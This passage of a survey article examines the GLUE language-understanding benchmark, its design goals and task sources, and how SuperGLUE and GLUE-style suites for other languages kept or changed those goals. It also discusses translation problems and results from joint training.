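# GLUE and the benchmarks named after it: which design goals were passed on

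## GLUE and what it was built to do

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English-language tasks that test computer systems on natural language understanding (NLU), the branch of language technology concerned with what a text means. A public website scores a system on all nine and ranks it by its average. Six researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in 2018. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) explain in *GLUE* that they built the benchmark because most systems that handled whole sentences could do only one job each and struggled with text unlike their training text.

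Within about a year of GLUE's release, OpenAI and Google had used it to report results for GPT and BERT, two of the most influential language models of the period. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 8,607 citations for GLUE, more than for any other entry in its table of language benchmarks. Other researchers built collections on the same pattern for other languages, single professions and other kinds of data. Many chose names modelled on GLUE's, such as CLUE, an early one for Chinese. Readers cannot tell from the name alone how much of GLUE's design a benchmark kept.

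### One model, one dataset

Bowman (2021), one of GLUE's authors, describes a task as an abstract specification of a skill, such as answering questions about a passage, and a benchmark as a concrete version of a task, with particular test examples in one variety of a language, on one subject, and one metric. Yang, in *Benchmarking*, a Stanford lecture, allows a benchmark to contain several datasets if it also has a way to aggregate the results. GLUE is a benchmark in Yang's sense, and each of its nine parts is a benchmark in Bowman's.

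For most of the field's history, a benchmark meant one dataset for one task. Johnson and Egelé trace the sequence from the Penn Treebank (sentences with their grammar marked up) in the early 1990s, through competitions in machine translation and document search, to SQuAD, a 2016 Stanford dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A team would pick one of these, design a model for it, train the model on that dataset's labelled examples and publish the score. A model for judging film reviews was usually unrelated to a model for spotting paraphrases, even if the same people had built both.

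Natural language inference (NLI) shows how narrow the results could be. In this task a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that NLI suits research on understanding particularly well, because a system needs to solve no other hard machine-learning problem to succeed at it. Translation, by contrast, also involves producing fluent output. The main NLI dataset until then, SNLI, drew all its first sentences from image captions. Williams and colleagues collected a new one, MultiNLI, from ten genres including fiction, phone calls and government reports, and tried the same model on both. Trained on SNLI, it got 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs right. Trained on MultiNLI, it got 60.7% of them. The task had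 not changed at all, only the style of the sentences. (Inside MultiNLI the picture was kinder: the model did about as well on genres missing from its training data as on the others, 72.1% against 72.3%.)

By 2018, researchers were increasingly building systems by pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting words from the words around them. In fine-tuning, the same model trains further on the labelled examples of one task. Most of what the model knows about English comes from pretraining, so fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's harder successor, identifies this combination as the common theme of GPT, BERT and the slightly earlier ELMo. A related approach, multi-task training, has one model learn several tasks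 at once, so that learning one can help with another. Both methods are interesting mainly for how much of what a model learns carries over to other tasks, which a leaderboard for a single dataset shows poorly.

### SentEval and decaNLP

Researchers who wanted to show that their models had learned something reusable were already testing them on several tasks. Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, complained that everyone prepared the data, chose a classifier to put on top of the model and tuned it in their own way. Many of the datasets were small, so these minor choices could change the results a lot.

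Their toolkit, SentEval, holds all of that constant. The user supplies one function that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. SentEval then trains a small classifier on those vectors for each task, with standard settings. For tasks with two sentences, the user's model produces a separate vector for each, u and v, and the classifier receives u, v, their absolute difference |u − v| and their elementwise product. Differences in score should then come almost entirely from the vectors.

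In their own tests, reusable vectors still mostly did worse than methods trained directly on the task. The best reusable encoder reached 76.2% accuracy on paraphrases, compared with 80.4% for a directly trained method, and 81.1% on one set of film reviews, compared with 83.1%. It did better on one inference dataset, with 86.3% compared with 84.5%.

The GLUE paper makes two criticisms of SentEval. The more basic one is that SentEval requires a model to turn each sentence into a vector before comparing sentences, so the model cannot align the words of one with the words of the other. The best systems for inference, translation and question answering at the time all relied on this kind of alignment, called attention, so SentEval could not test their methods. The other criticism is that several of SentEval's tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis, and a couple were so nearly solved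 that scores on them carried little information.

McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) introduced the decaNLP benchmark in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, shortly after GLUE's first launch. They argued that general models could not emerge from work on "a single metric, dataset, and task", so they recast ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and writing database queries, as answering a question about a context. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question is what its German translation would be. For inference, the context is the first sentence, and the question contains the second along with the three possible labels. Because the question identifies the task, a single model can do all ten with no task-specific parts. Each task is scored from 0 to 100, and the ten scores add up to a "decaScore" out of 1,000.

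The best jointly trained model in the paper scored 571.7 on the development data. The scores of ten copies of the same network, each trained on one task, total about 586. McCann and colleagues leave that total out of their table because separate models have no mechanism for choosing between them. Sharing one network across tasks helped on some tasks and hurt badly on others. The score for extracting relations of unfamiliar kinds rose from 15.6 to 34.7, while the translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7.

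Wang and colleagues called decaNLP's goal "more ambitious but less immediately practical" than their own. They also wrote that it lacked a leaderboard, though McCann and colleagues had announced one. SentEval required a model's output to take a particular form, and decaNLP ruled out task-specific parts. GLUE allowed any kind of system, but Wang and colleagues tried to design the tests so that general systems would score highest.

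### The nine tasks

For GLUE, the system reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and gives a label or, in one task, a number. The tasks fall into three groups.

| Group | Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Linguistics books and articles | 8,500 |
| Single sentence | SST-2 | Is the opinion positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,000 |
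| Similarity and paraphrase | MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,700 |
| Similarity and paraphrase | STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Headlines, captions, inference data | 7,000 |
| Similarity and paraphrase | QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | The website Quora | 364,000 |
| Inference | MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Ten genres of speech and writing | 393,000 |
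| Inference | QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia | 108,000 |
| Inference | RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 |
| Inference | WNLI | Does the sentence still follow after a name replaces its pronoun? | Fiction books | 634 |

CoLA differs from the other GLUE tasks in testing grammar more than meaning. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected its 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, where they were already marked as acceptable or not. "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is acceptable and "many evidence was provided" is not. Other cases are subtler, and any native speaker can hear that "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is fine and that "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not, usually without being able to say why. Linguists treat such judgments as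 their main evidence about what people know when they know a grammar. The labels are open to dispute, since five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, agreed with them 86% of the time on average.

In MRPC, a paraphrase corpus that SentEval also included, annotators labeled "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester" and "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy" as paraphrases. Only the second sentence says that use in the third trimester is occasional, so the label does not require logical equivalence.

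MNLI is GLUE's name for MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs are labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. In a pair from the 9/11 Commission's report, "the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails that the controller "got" one. "Met my first girlfriend that way" contradicts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The neutral cases can be arguable. "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labeled neutral, but one of the four people who rechecked the pair thought the first sentence entailed the second.

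GLUE adapted some older datasets to its sentence-pair format. RTE merges the data of four annual competitions. QNLI is based on SQuAD, in which a system has to find the answer to a question inside a paragraph, and pairs the question with individual sentences from the paragraph. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles. McCann and colleagues quote a typical one, "Joan made sure to thank Susan for the help she had received," in which the system has to work out who "she" is. Changing "received" to "given" changes the answer from Joan to Susan. In WNLI, the system sees the sentence alongside a copy with "Joan" or "Susan" in place of "she" and judges whether the copy follows from the original.

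MNLI has roughly 620 times as many training examples as WNLI. GLUE's authors put that imbalance there on purpose.

### Six features to look for in the successors

Six features of this design matter for judging the benchmarks that came later, and GLUE's authors described nearly all of them outright.

GLUE's tasks came from datasets the field already accepted. Wang and colleagues stress that "none of the datasets in GLUE were created from scratch for the benchmark", and say they chose them to cover a range of genres, sizes and degrees of difficulty. They probably preferred existing datasets because researchers knew and trusted them and had some idea of their faults. The same group was more explicit when it built the successor, requiring existing public training data to avoid the "risks involved in newly-created datasets".

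GLUE was also designed so that "good performance should require a model to share substantial knowledge" across the tasks. No rule enforces this, so anyone may train nine separate models and submit their combined predictions. The incentive to share knowledge comes from the small datasets. A model that starts from nothing can learn very little from WNLI's 634 examples or RTE's 2,500, whereas a model that has already learned about inference from MNLI, or about English from raw text, has a head start. WNLI also counts as much as MNLI in the average score. The GLUE paper predicted that the tasks with little data would eventually make training a separate model for each task "uncompetitive".

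GLUE combines its nine results into one overall score, the macro-average, which is the plain mean of the task scores. Bowman explains in *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* that this score was meant for machine-learning researchers from outside the language field, who had begun testing their techniques on language tasks but did not always choose tasks that were still open problems. A single number, supplied with data, baselines and code, let them take part without having to judge which tasks mattered. That purpose is more modest than measuring general understanding, which matters when someone reads the average as such a measure.

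GLUE also has private test labels and a public leaderboard open to any kind of model. A team downloads the test sentences, runs its system on them and uploads the predictions. The website scores them and posts the result. The test labels for four of the nine tasks had never been public. A system only has to take in a sentence or a pair of sentences and make the required prediction for every task. It need not produce vectors or use the same parts for different tasks.

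GLUE also includes a diagnostic set, a small collection of sentence pairs that experts wrote or edited by hand and tagged by linguistic phenomenon, such as negation. It does not count towards GLUE's average score. Wang and colleagues offered it "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool", and hoped it would encourage systems that solve the tasks using meaning instead of surface patterns.

The last feature is difficulty beyond current systems, and the 2018 paper is much vaguer about it. The paper says GLUE was meant to be "both diverse and difficult" and faults SentEval for including nearly solved tasks. It concludes from the low baseline scores that solving GLUE was beyond current methods. But it sets no minimum difficulty for a task, and the tasks were chosen to cover a *range* of difficulty, which allows some fairly easy ones. Difficulty became a stated criterion only in SuperGLUE, where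 each task had to be too hard for the best systems of the time, yet something that most English speakers with a college education could do. Wang and colleagues tested the candidates on a BERT model and on human volunteers or paid workers, and dropped those that were too easy for the model or too hard for untrained people. It is fair to hold later benchmarks to this standard, but it was introduced a year after GLUE.

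### Aim and format

GLUE's stated goal was "to spur development of generalizable NLU systems". Wang and colleagues wrote that people understand language in a way that is "general, flexible, and robust", and wanted models that would do more than detect superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs. Bowman described the goal more specifically as a model that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task", and so needs only enough examples to find out what the possible answers are.

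GLUE's website presents nine English tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs, with an average score and a ranking. This format only partly fits the benchmark's aim. By Bowman's standard the large tasks are not relevant, because a model trained on 393,000 inference examples has had much more than an introduction to the labels. RTE and WNLI come closest to testing what he describes. GLUE also covers only a small part of language use, with no long documents and no writing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that calling the suite a general evaluation suggests that success on these particular tasks is at least progress towards language understanding as a whole.

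Of the six features, the reward for shared knowledge and the difficulty are most closely tied to the aim. The others make the benchmark trustworthy, convenient or informative, and would do the same for a benchmark with quite different purposes. An average, for example, does not depend on whether one general system or nine specialists produced the scores. If a team assembled nine tasks in another language, each with a hundred thousand training examples, and ranked systems by the mean, the result would look just like GLUE, but nine separate models might do perfectly well on it.

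## Where the tasks come from: SuperGLUE and the suites for other languages

Wang and colleagues assembled GLUE from English datasets that other researchers had already built. Teams building a similar benchmark for Korean or Turkish often could not do this, because no dataset existed for many tasks. Some teams collected what they could find and asked colleagues for more. Others wrote every task themselves or machine-translated the English tasks. How a team obtained its tasks probably affects what the benchmark measures more than its name does.

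### SuperGLUE

The group that created GLUE also made its first revision, SuperGLUE, and stayed with English. About a year after GLUE's launch, the best systems were scoring above the estimate of human performance on it, so the group looked for harder tasks. This time Wang and colleagues wrote down six requirements. Each task had to test whether a system understands and reasons about English text, meet a standard of difficulty, and have existing public training data. It also needed a fairly simple input and output format, a licence that lets researchers use and redistribute the data, and an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgments.

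The metric requirement rules out some tasks in which a system writes text, such as summarisation. Programs usually score such text by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference text, and Wang and colleagues did not trust those counts. The difficulty requirement, that an ordinary college-educated person can do the task, rules out tasks that need specialist knowledge, so "general" in SuperGLUE partly means "non-specialist". Wang and colleagues gave medical notes and scientific papers as examples of what they excluded.

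SuperGLUE found its tasks through a public call to NLP researchers, which brought in about 30 proposals. Many were rejected because they had unsuitable licences or complicated formats, or because systems already did too well on them. Trials with a BERT model and with people then reduced the list to eight.

| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
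| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | Google queries, Wikipedia | 9,427 |
| CB | Does a short text entail a clause inside it, contradict it, or neither? | Newspaper, fiction, phone calls | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | Blogs, a photography encyclopedia | 400 |
| MultiRC | Which candidate answers to a question about a paragraph are true? | Seven domains, including news and fiction | 5,100 |
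| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a sentence about a news story? | CNN, Daily Mail | 101,000 |
| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | News, Wikipedia | 2,500 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | Dictionaries and word databases | 6,000 |
| WSC | Does a marked pronoun refer to a marked noun? | Fiction books | 554 |

In one COPA item, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the model has to choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. A WiC item pairs "Room and board" with "He nailed boards across the windows", and the right answer is that "board" has a different sense in each.

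SuperGLUE keeps two tasks from GLUE, RTE and the pronoun puzzles. When GLUE launched, systems scored about 56% on RTE, little better than guessing. By the middle of 2019 they reached 86.3%, still nearly eight points below people. On the pronoun task, many teams had submitted the more common label for every example, until a few found a way to generate extra training data and got 90.4%, compared with about 96% for people. For this task, SuperGLUE marks a pronoun and a noun, and systems must decide whether they refer to the same thing, whereas GLUE presented the puzzle as a pair of sentences.

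Selecting tasks that BERT did badly on in 2019 also selects for weaknesses particular to BERT, and a different model might do well on the same tasks. The human trial at least removes tasks that are hard because they are confusing. Few teams working on other languages had 30 proposals to choose from.

### Collecting tasks for Chinese

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) also began *CLUE* with a list of criteria. They wanted tasks that were well defined, easy to process, and difficult but not impossible, and that varied in kind, text length and amount of training data. These criteria are close to SuperGLUE's, but they also wanted the tasks to be useful in real applications and, ideally, to test things specific to Chinese, such as its four-character idioms.

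The CLUE team looked for tasks by searching the literature and asking Chinese researchers for suggestions. They rejected some suggestions because the tasks were badly defined. They rejected others, such as named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), because the field did not normally count them as language understanding. They kept seven existing datasets and made two more because Chinese had few public tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs.

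The tasks reflect this interest in usefulness. One is to sort 17,332 descriptions of phone apps into 119 categories, and another is to decide whether two customer-service questions mean the same thing. In one of the two new tasks, the system gets the abstract of a Chinese scientific paper with some keywords and must decide whether all of them are the paper's real keywords. Wang and colleagues had given scientific papers as an example of material to exclude.

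The idiom task meets the last criterion most directly. The system fills in an idiom missing from a passage of a novel, essay or news story, choosing from ten candidates. These come from a pool of 3,848 idioms and include several close in meaning to the right one. This task would be hard to produce by translating English data. Elsewhere Xu and colleagues kept GLUE's kinds of task but used Chinese text. For inference they took a dataset of about 56,000 pairs in which students majoring in languages had written the second sentences, following MultiNLI's method. They considered its original Chinese text more suitable than the translated text in XNLI. For the pronoun task, which was also new, they picked sentences by hand from 36 contemporary literary works, and linguists marked what each pronoun referred to, which gave 1,838 questions.

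### Writing everything new for Korean

Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *KLUE*, made all eight of their tasks themselves. They did not put together existing datasets, as most benchmark builders do, partly because the data might be under copyright, and a benchmark that some people cannot legally copy is a poor common standard. Existing data might also contain social prejudice, private information or annotation artifacts, which are traces of the way annotators worked that let a system guess the label. Starting from raw text let them deal with these problems in advance.

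The KLUE team began with ten sources of Korean text, including news headlines, Wikipedia and Airbnb reviews, all free to copy and adapt. They used rules and machine-learning models to remove toxic, biased or private material, and told annotators to mark any that remained. The team often dropped examples that annotators could not easily agree on.

KLUE describes many existing Korean datasets as a poor fit for Korean because their makers designed them as part of multilingual sets. Korean attaches grammatical particles to the ends of words, so the end of a name often falls in the middle of a word. KLUE therefore scores named-entity recognition by character as well as by whole name.

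GLUE preferred old datasets because the field knew their faults, whereas KLUE (Park et al.) treated those faults as a reason to build new ones. I do not think either position is wrong, but KLUE's takes a lot more resources. The paper has 31 authors, some at large companies such as Naver and Kakao Enterprise.

KLUE's tasks also go well beyond GLUE's. Topic classification, sentence similarity and inference would look familiar to a GLUE user, and question answering to a SuperGLUE user. KLUE adds dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which), relation extraction (deciding how two named things are related) and dialogue state tracking (keeping a record of what the user wants during a conversation). It also includes named-entity recognition, which Xu and colleagues had rejected as not really a test of understanding. Labelling every word or filling in a form from a conversation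 needs a different output layer from classifying a sentence, so KLUE gives up much of the simple format that GLUE required.

Japan's JGLUE, like KLUE, avoids translating English tasks.

### Translating the English tasks

Translation is cheaper, and it makes scores in two languages seem comparable. Park and colleagues name two multilingual benchmarks, XGLUE and XTREME, as examples of this approach, and complain that it misses the social side of language and introduces artifacts. That criticism is only partly fair to XGLUE. Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020) report in *RussianSuperGLUE* that XGLUE has 11 tasks in 19 languages. Its Russian data include a translated inference set, but also a set for labelling parts of speech and two sets taken from a commercial news website. XTREME, with nine tasks in 40 languages, relies more on translation. Professional translators produced almost half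 its datasets from English.

Shavrina and colleagues objected that most benchmarks made progress in machine intelligence "anglo-centric", and modelled their Russian suite on SuperGLUE. Three of its nine parts are nevertheless translations from English: a diagnostic set, the cause-and-effect task and the pronoun puzzles. Professional translators and linguists worked on the diagnostic set so that each example would still test the same phenomenon, and professional editors worked on the cause-and-effect task. Shavrina and colleagues converted an existing Russian dataset to the format of WiC for the word-sense task, and collected the remaining five parts from Russian text.

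For the new entailment task, they searched a large web corpus with rules and corrected the results by hand. For example, the first sentence had to contain a verb of thinking or saying, with the second attached to it by a conjunction. Rules like that can leave a pattern in the data that a system might learn instead of the task.

Portuguese has relied on machine translation the most. In 2020 Gomes released PLUE, an automatic translation of GLUE into Brazilian Portuguese. *Advancing Neural Encoding of Portuguese with Transformer Albertina PT-* (2023), which describes a Portuguese model named Albertina, used four of PLUE's tasks and translated the same four into European Portuguese with the commercial service DeepL. *PORTULAN ExtraGLUE Datasets and Models* (Osório, Leite et al., 2024) then used DeepL to translate most of GLUE and SuperGLUE into both varieties, and closely examined the problems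 that resulted.

### What translation changes

The Portuguese suite leaves out several tasks. It omits CoLA, the test of acceptable English, because a translation program tends to repair bad sentences. DeepL turned "They drank the pub" into the Portuguese for "They drank in the pub", which is acceptable, so the label "unacceptable" would be wrong. The suite also omits WiC, because it depends on the senses of particular words, and ReCoRD, because it depends on names. Two question-and-inference collections were too large to translate in full. Eleven tasks and two diagnostic sets remained.

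DeepL translates names inconsistently, which caused problems. One WNLI item reads "Jane gave Joan candy because she wasn't hungry", but the European Portuguese version calls both women Joana, so the item no longer tests which woman the pronoun refers to. Grammatical gender causes a subtler problem. English nouns such as "investigator" and "witness" have no grammatical gender, but in Portuguese *investigador* is masculine and *testemunha* is feminine. Where the English "she" could refer to the investigator, the Portuguese *ela* can refer only to the witness, which changes the correct label.

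Three of the authors checked 50 random examples from each dataset in each variety. They found no wrong labels in the film reviews or in the paraphrase and similarity sets. In SuperGLUE's gender-bias diagnostic, 10% of the European Portuguese labels were wrong, and in WNLI 4% to 6% were. BoolQ had translation errors in about a fifth of its examples but wrong labels in only 2%, so a bad translation often leaves the answer intact. In a sample of 50, 2% is a single example, and a dataset with 3% wrong labels would still produce a sample with none about one time in five.

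A tool meant to improve translations can do the same damage as DeepL did to CoLA. For the Luxembourgish entailment task in *LTZGLUE*, Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) found an existing machine translation of RTE full of grammar and vocabulary mistakes. They told one ChatGPT model to improve the text without changing its meaning, and had another check the labels. The second model flagged nearly 10% of the labels as wrong. The first had often "corrected" contradictions and factual errors that were there on purpose, as examples of non-entailment. The team restored these by hand.

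Differences in grammar can also remove the distinctions that a task depends on. Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, translated only one GLUE task into Turkish, the sentence-similarity set STS-B, on the grounds that sentences like "A man is riding a horse" are much the same in any language. But Turkish has no articles, so "The woman is playing the flute" and "A woman is playing a flute" become the same sentence. Altinok removed such pairs, along with duplicates and poor translations, which reduced the set from 8,630 pairs to 3,060. About 40 items needed cultural replacements, such as a bumper car for a mechanical bull and İzmir for Delaware.

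Altinok left the pronoun puzzles out of TrGLUE. Keeping their ambiguity would mean writing Turkish that no native speaker would write. In one of the English puzzles, someone pushes a pin through a carrot, and the next sentence is "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole." A reader needs to know something about pins and carrots to work out what "it" is. A Turkish speaker would naturally write *havuçta bir delik vardı*, "there was a hole in the carrot", which removes the ambiguity. Turkish also omits the subject wherever the context makes it clear. Altinok's parser found no subject in 73.6% of the main and other finite clauses in TrGLUE, compared with 0.5% in English GLUE.

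That is a good argument against translating WNLI, but a weaker one against any Turkish test of this skill, because Xu and colleagues took their Chinese pronoun puzzles from Chinese novels rather than from the English set. Altinok also relies on linguistic analysis of examples and does not test how models or readers handle translated items.

In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) ran an experiment on Hebrew. The only Hebrew inference datasets were translations from English, including a Hebrew MultiNLI. They made a new one, HEntailment, from five datasets of text originally written in Hebrew that people had annotated for other purposes. A question about a passage and its marked answer together make a statement that the passage entails, and an article also entails its summary. To get contradictions, they used rules to change a detail such as a name or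 number, and a language model filtered out the failures. For neutral pairs, they matched each text with a similar sentence from a different document.

They then trained models on the translated MultiNLI and tested them on the Hebrew data. They scored each model from 0 to 1 with macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels. Among the six text-generating models, the three that started out weakest gained 0.01 to 0.19. The three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29, mostly on neutral pairs. Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that translated and native data are not reliable substitutes for each other.

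I think the conclusion about substitutes is established, but I am less sure about the cause. In MultiNLI, a person wrote each neutral sentence while looking at the first sentence of the pair, whereas in HEntailment the neutral sentence comes from another document. A model that has learned one meaning of "neutral" could fail on the other even without translation. Keinan and Tsarfaty offer translation only as a partial explanation.

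A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to predict the label, still got 57.8% of the translated MultiNLI examples right and 42.4% of the HEntailment ones, where guessing gives 33.3%. So translation can carry the faults of an English dataset into the new language. Keinan and Tsarfaty also point out that developers often train multilingual models on translated text, which tends to be simpler and more literal than ordinary writing, so a high score on a translated test may mean only that the model is good at translated Hebrew.

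Osório and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that translated text is arguably a dialect of its own, but defend it as a stand-in that is good enough for comparing models. The results for the weaker Hebrew models give that view some support, but those for the stronger models are evidence against it. Researchers still use translated tests. *NorBERTo* (2026) introduces a new Portuguese model and evaluates it on three tasks from PLUE, including WNLI.

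### The suites of 2025 and 2026

Recent teams have mostly mixed the methods. They used original text where they had it, and translation for inference and similarity, the tasks for which their languages had the least data.

Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2025) had few public datasets to choose from when they built Sinhala-GLUE, which they describe in *Sinhala Encoder-only Language Models and Evaluation*. Sinhala has more than 17 million speakers, but only 1.14% of papers on processing it have released their data in a public repository. Sinhala-GLUE has six tasks, although the paper's introduction gives the number as nine. Five use existing datasets. In the new one, the system decides whether a headline belongs to a news article, and the wrong headlines share many words with the article so that the choice is not trivial. The team excluded machine-translated data, except for a similarity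 dataset that people had corrected and relabelled. They also dropped two news-classification tasks on which models already scored about 0.95 out of 1, because the articles contained obvious hints. They chose the name because they argued that Sinhala needed a benchmark like GLUE.

Ranasinghe and Plum co-wrote both the Sinhala and the Luxembourgish papers, and the Luxembourgish suite has a headline task of the same kind. Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers. Plum and colleagues count eight tasks, one of them a yes-or-no version of another, and they made most of these themselves. For the grammar task, for instance, they took correct sentences from an online dictionary and added errors, such as a wrong verb ending or a missing word. The repaired entailment set and a set of voice assistant commands are translations. A native speaker translated the 66 test examples for the voice assistant task,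 and its training set is a machine translation into German. Plum and colleagues present ltzGLUE as a Luxembourgish version of a popular benchmark and compare its size with GLUE's nine tasks.

Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025), in *skLEP*, put together nine tasks for Slovak. Five already existed, three are translations, and one, on hate speech, is new. They compared five translation systems on 90 sentences, and DeepL came out best. DeepL would have cost too much for the inference set, with its 392,702 training pairs, so they used a free system that had come fourth. Native speakers edited the translations. The researchers describe skLEP as "GLUE-style", and its name echoes GLUE in Slovak, where *lep* is a word for something sticky.

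The name of the French suite COLE, short for "COrpus for Langue understanding Evaluation", may be a similar joke, since *colle* is French for glue. In *COLE*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) gathered 23 existing datasets, of which at least six are translations from English and four deal with the French of Quebec, including a test of local expressions. They justify the new suite by arguing that FLUE, an earlier French suite with six tasks, is too narrow and lacks entailment, paraphrase and sentiment tasks, but their own description of FLUE a page later includes all three. FLUE does lack question answering and idioms, so the complaint is partly justified.

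Two Turkish suites appeared within four months. In *CETVEL* (Turkish for "ruler"), Er, Kesen and colleagues (2025) collect 23 tasks in seven categories, nearly all from public datasets. They made one task themselves, on words that differ only by a circumflex, such as *hala* (aunt) and *hâlâ* (still). They criticise machine-translated benchmarks for their Western bias and include tests on Turkish proverbs, riddles and history, but their similarity set is a machine translation and their inference sets are Turkish versions of English ones.

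Altinok's TrGLUE keeps the GLUE name and has counterparts to eight of GLUE's nine tasks. Staying close to GLUE was also practical, because software written to score GLUE runs on TrGLUE without changes. Seven of the tasks start from Turkish text, though some of these also use English data. For the duplicate-question task, Altinok translated the English dataset, trained a classifier on it, and let the classifier label the Turkish pairs it was confident about. People judged about 40,000 of the roughly 369,000 pairs, so although the questions are natural Turkish, most of the labels come from a model trained on translated English questions.

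The table also includes the Bulgarian suite from *bgGLUE* (2023), which collects existing datasets and adds standard training and test splits to those that had none.

| Name | Year | Language | Tasks | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | English | 8 | Existing datasets, two of them from GLUE |
| FLUE | 2020 | French | 6 | Existing datasets, including translated inference data |
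| CLUE | 2020 | Chinese | 9 | Seven existing, two new |
| XGLUE | 2020 | 19 languages | 11 | Original and translated data |
| RussianSuperGLUE | 2020 | Russian | 9 | Five new, three translated, one converted |
| KLUE | 2021 | Korean | 8 | All new |
| bgGLUE | 2023 | Bulgarian | 9 | Existing datasets |
| ExtraGLUE | 2024 | Portuguese | 11 | Machine translation of GLUE and SuperGLUE |
| Sinhala-GLUE | 2025 | Sinhala | 6 | Five existing, one new |
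| skLEP | 2025 | Slovak | 9 | Five existing, three translated, one new |
| Cetvel | 2025 | Turkish | 23 | Existing datasets, several translated, and one new |
| COLE | 2025 | French | 23 | Existing datasets, at least six translated |
| TrGLUE | 2025 | Turkish | 8 | Seven new, one translated |
| ltzGLUE | 2026 | Luxembourgish | 8 | Mostly new, two translated |

### What "general" comes to mean

In the GLUE paper, "general" described the systems the benchmark was meant to encourage, ones that process language in a way "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset". The teams that built suites for other languages had a different concern. Xu and colleagues wrote that without a benchmark it was hard for researchers to check how good their Chinese models were. Altinok found the Turkish datasets scattered and incomplete, and Plum and colleagues found the same for Luxembourgish. These teams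 wanted a general benchmark to be one place where anyone could test a model on a reasonable spread of tasks in their language.

CLUE, FLUE, KLUE and PLUE replace the G in GLUE, which stands for "General", with the initial of the language they cover.

A benchmark can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Much of ltzGLUE's text comes from one news broadcaster and Wikipedia, and much of Sinhala-GLUE's comes from news sites and Twitter. A model that handled little besides news text well could score highly on either without working well across genres. But the benchmarks may still be enough for these teams to find out whether a model trained on their own language beats a multilingual one.

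XGLUE is the exception because it is designed to test whether a model that has learned a task in one language can do it in another, which an English benchmark cannot measure. This is close to GLUE's goal of testing whether a model generalizes across tasks.

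## Rewarding knowledge shared across tasks

Wang and colleagues used small datasets and an equal-weighted average to reward knowledge shared across tasks, rather than a rule. Five of GLUE's nine tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples. A nine-point gain on RTE raises a system's overall score by one point, as does a nine-point gain on MNLI, which has more than 150 times as much training data.

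GLUE's designers expected other approaches to outperform training one model per task "with no pretraining or other outside sources of knowledge". To do well, a system could learn the nine tasks together or learn something useful for all of them beforehand. The GLUE paper's experiments mostly tested learning the tasks together, but the systems that later topped the leaderboard owed more to pretraining.

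### Nine tasks in one network

Wang and colleagues' baseline was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. In the joint version, all nine tasks shared one network, with a small separate classifier for each. Each training step used one task, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its training set, so WNLI came up about once in 1,500 steps. They compared this with nine separate copies of the network, one for each task. They did not tune each copy for its task, so the copies were weaker than the best specialised systems of the time.

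The GLUE paper tested six variants of the network. The best one used attention and ELMo's pretrained word representations, and scored 70.0 with joint training and 66.5 without. Joint training raised the average score for four of the six variants, but lowered it by up to 1.1 points for the two that used CoVe, word representations taken from a translation model.

For the best variant, most of the 3.5-point gain came from small tasks, as the design intended. The score on the sentence-similarity task (7,000 examples) rose by about 19 points, which accounts for more than half of the total gain, and RTE accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.9%. Scores on the two largest tasks, MNLI and QQP, fell by two to three points each. WNLI has the least data, so in principle it should have rewarded shared knowledge the most, but it contributed nothing. It was too hard for any of these systems, and none did better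 than the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer.

Joint training also lowered the scores of five of the six variants on GLUE's diagnostic set. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is uninformed guessing, the best separately trained system scored 28 and the best jointly trained one scored 22. Each system labels the diagnostic pairs with its MNLI classifier, and Wang and colleagues suspected "destructive interference" between MNLI and the other tasks. The drop in MNLI scores fits that explanation. The network with the highest average was therefore worse at inference than its separately trained counterpart.

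### Learning from raw text first

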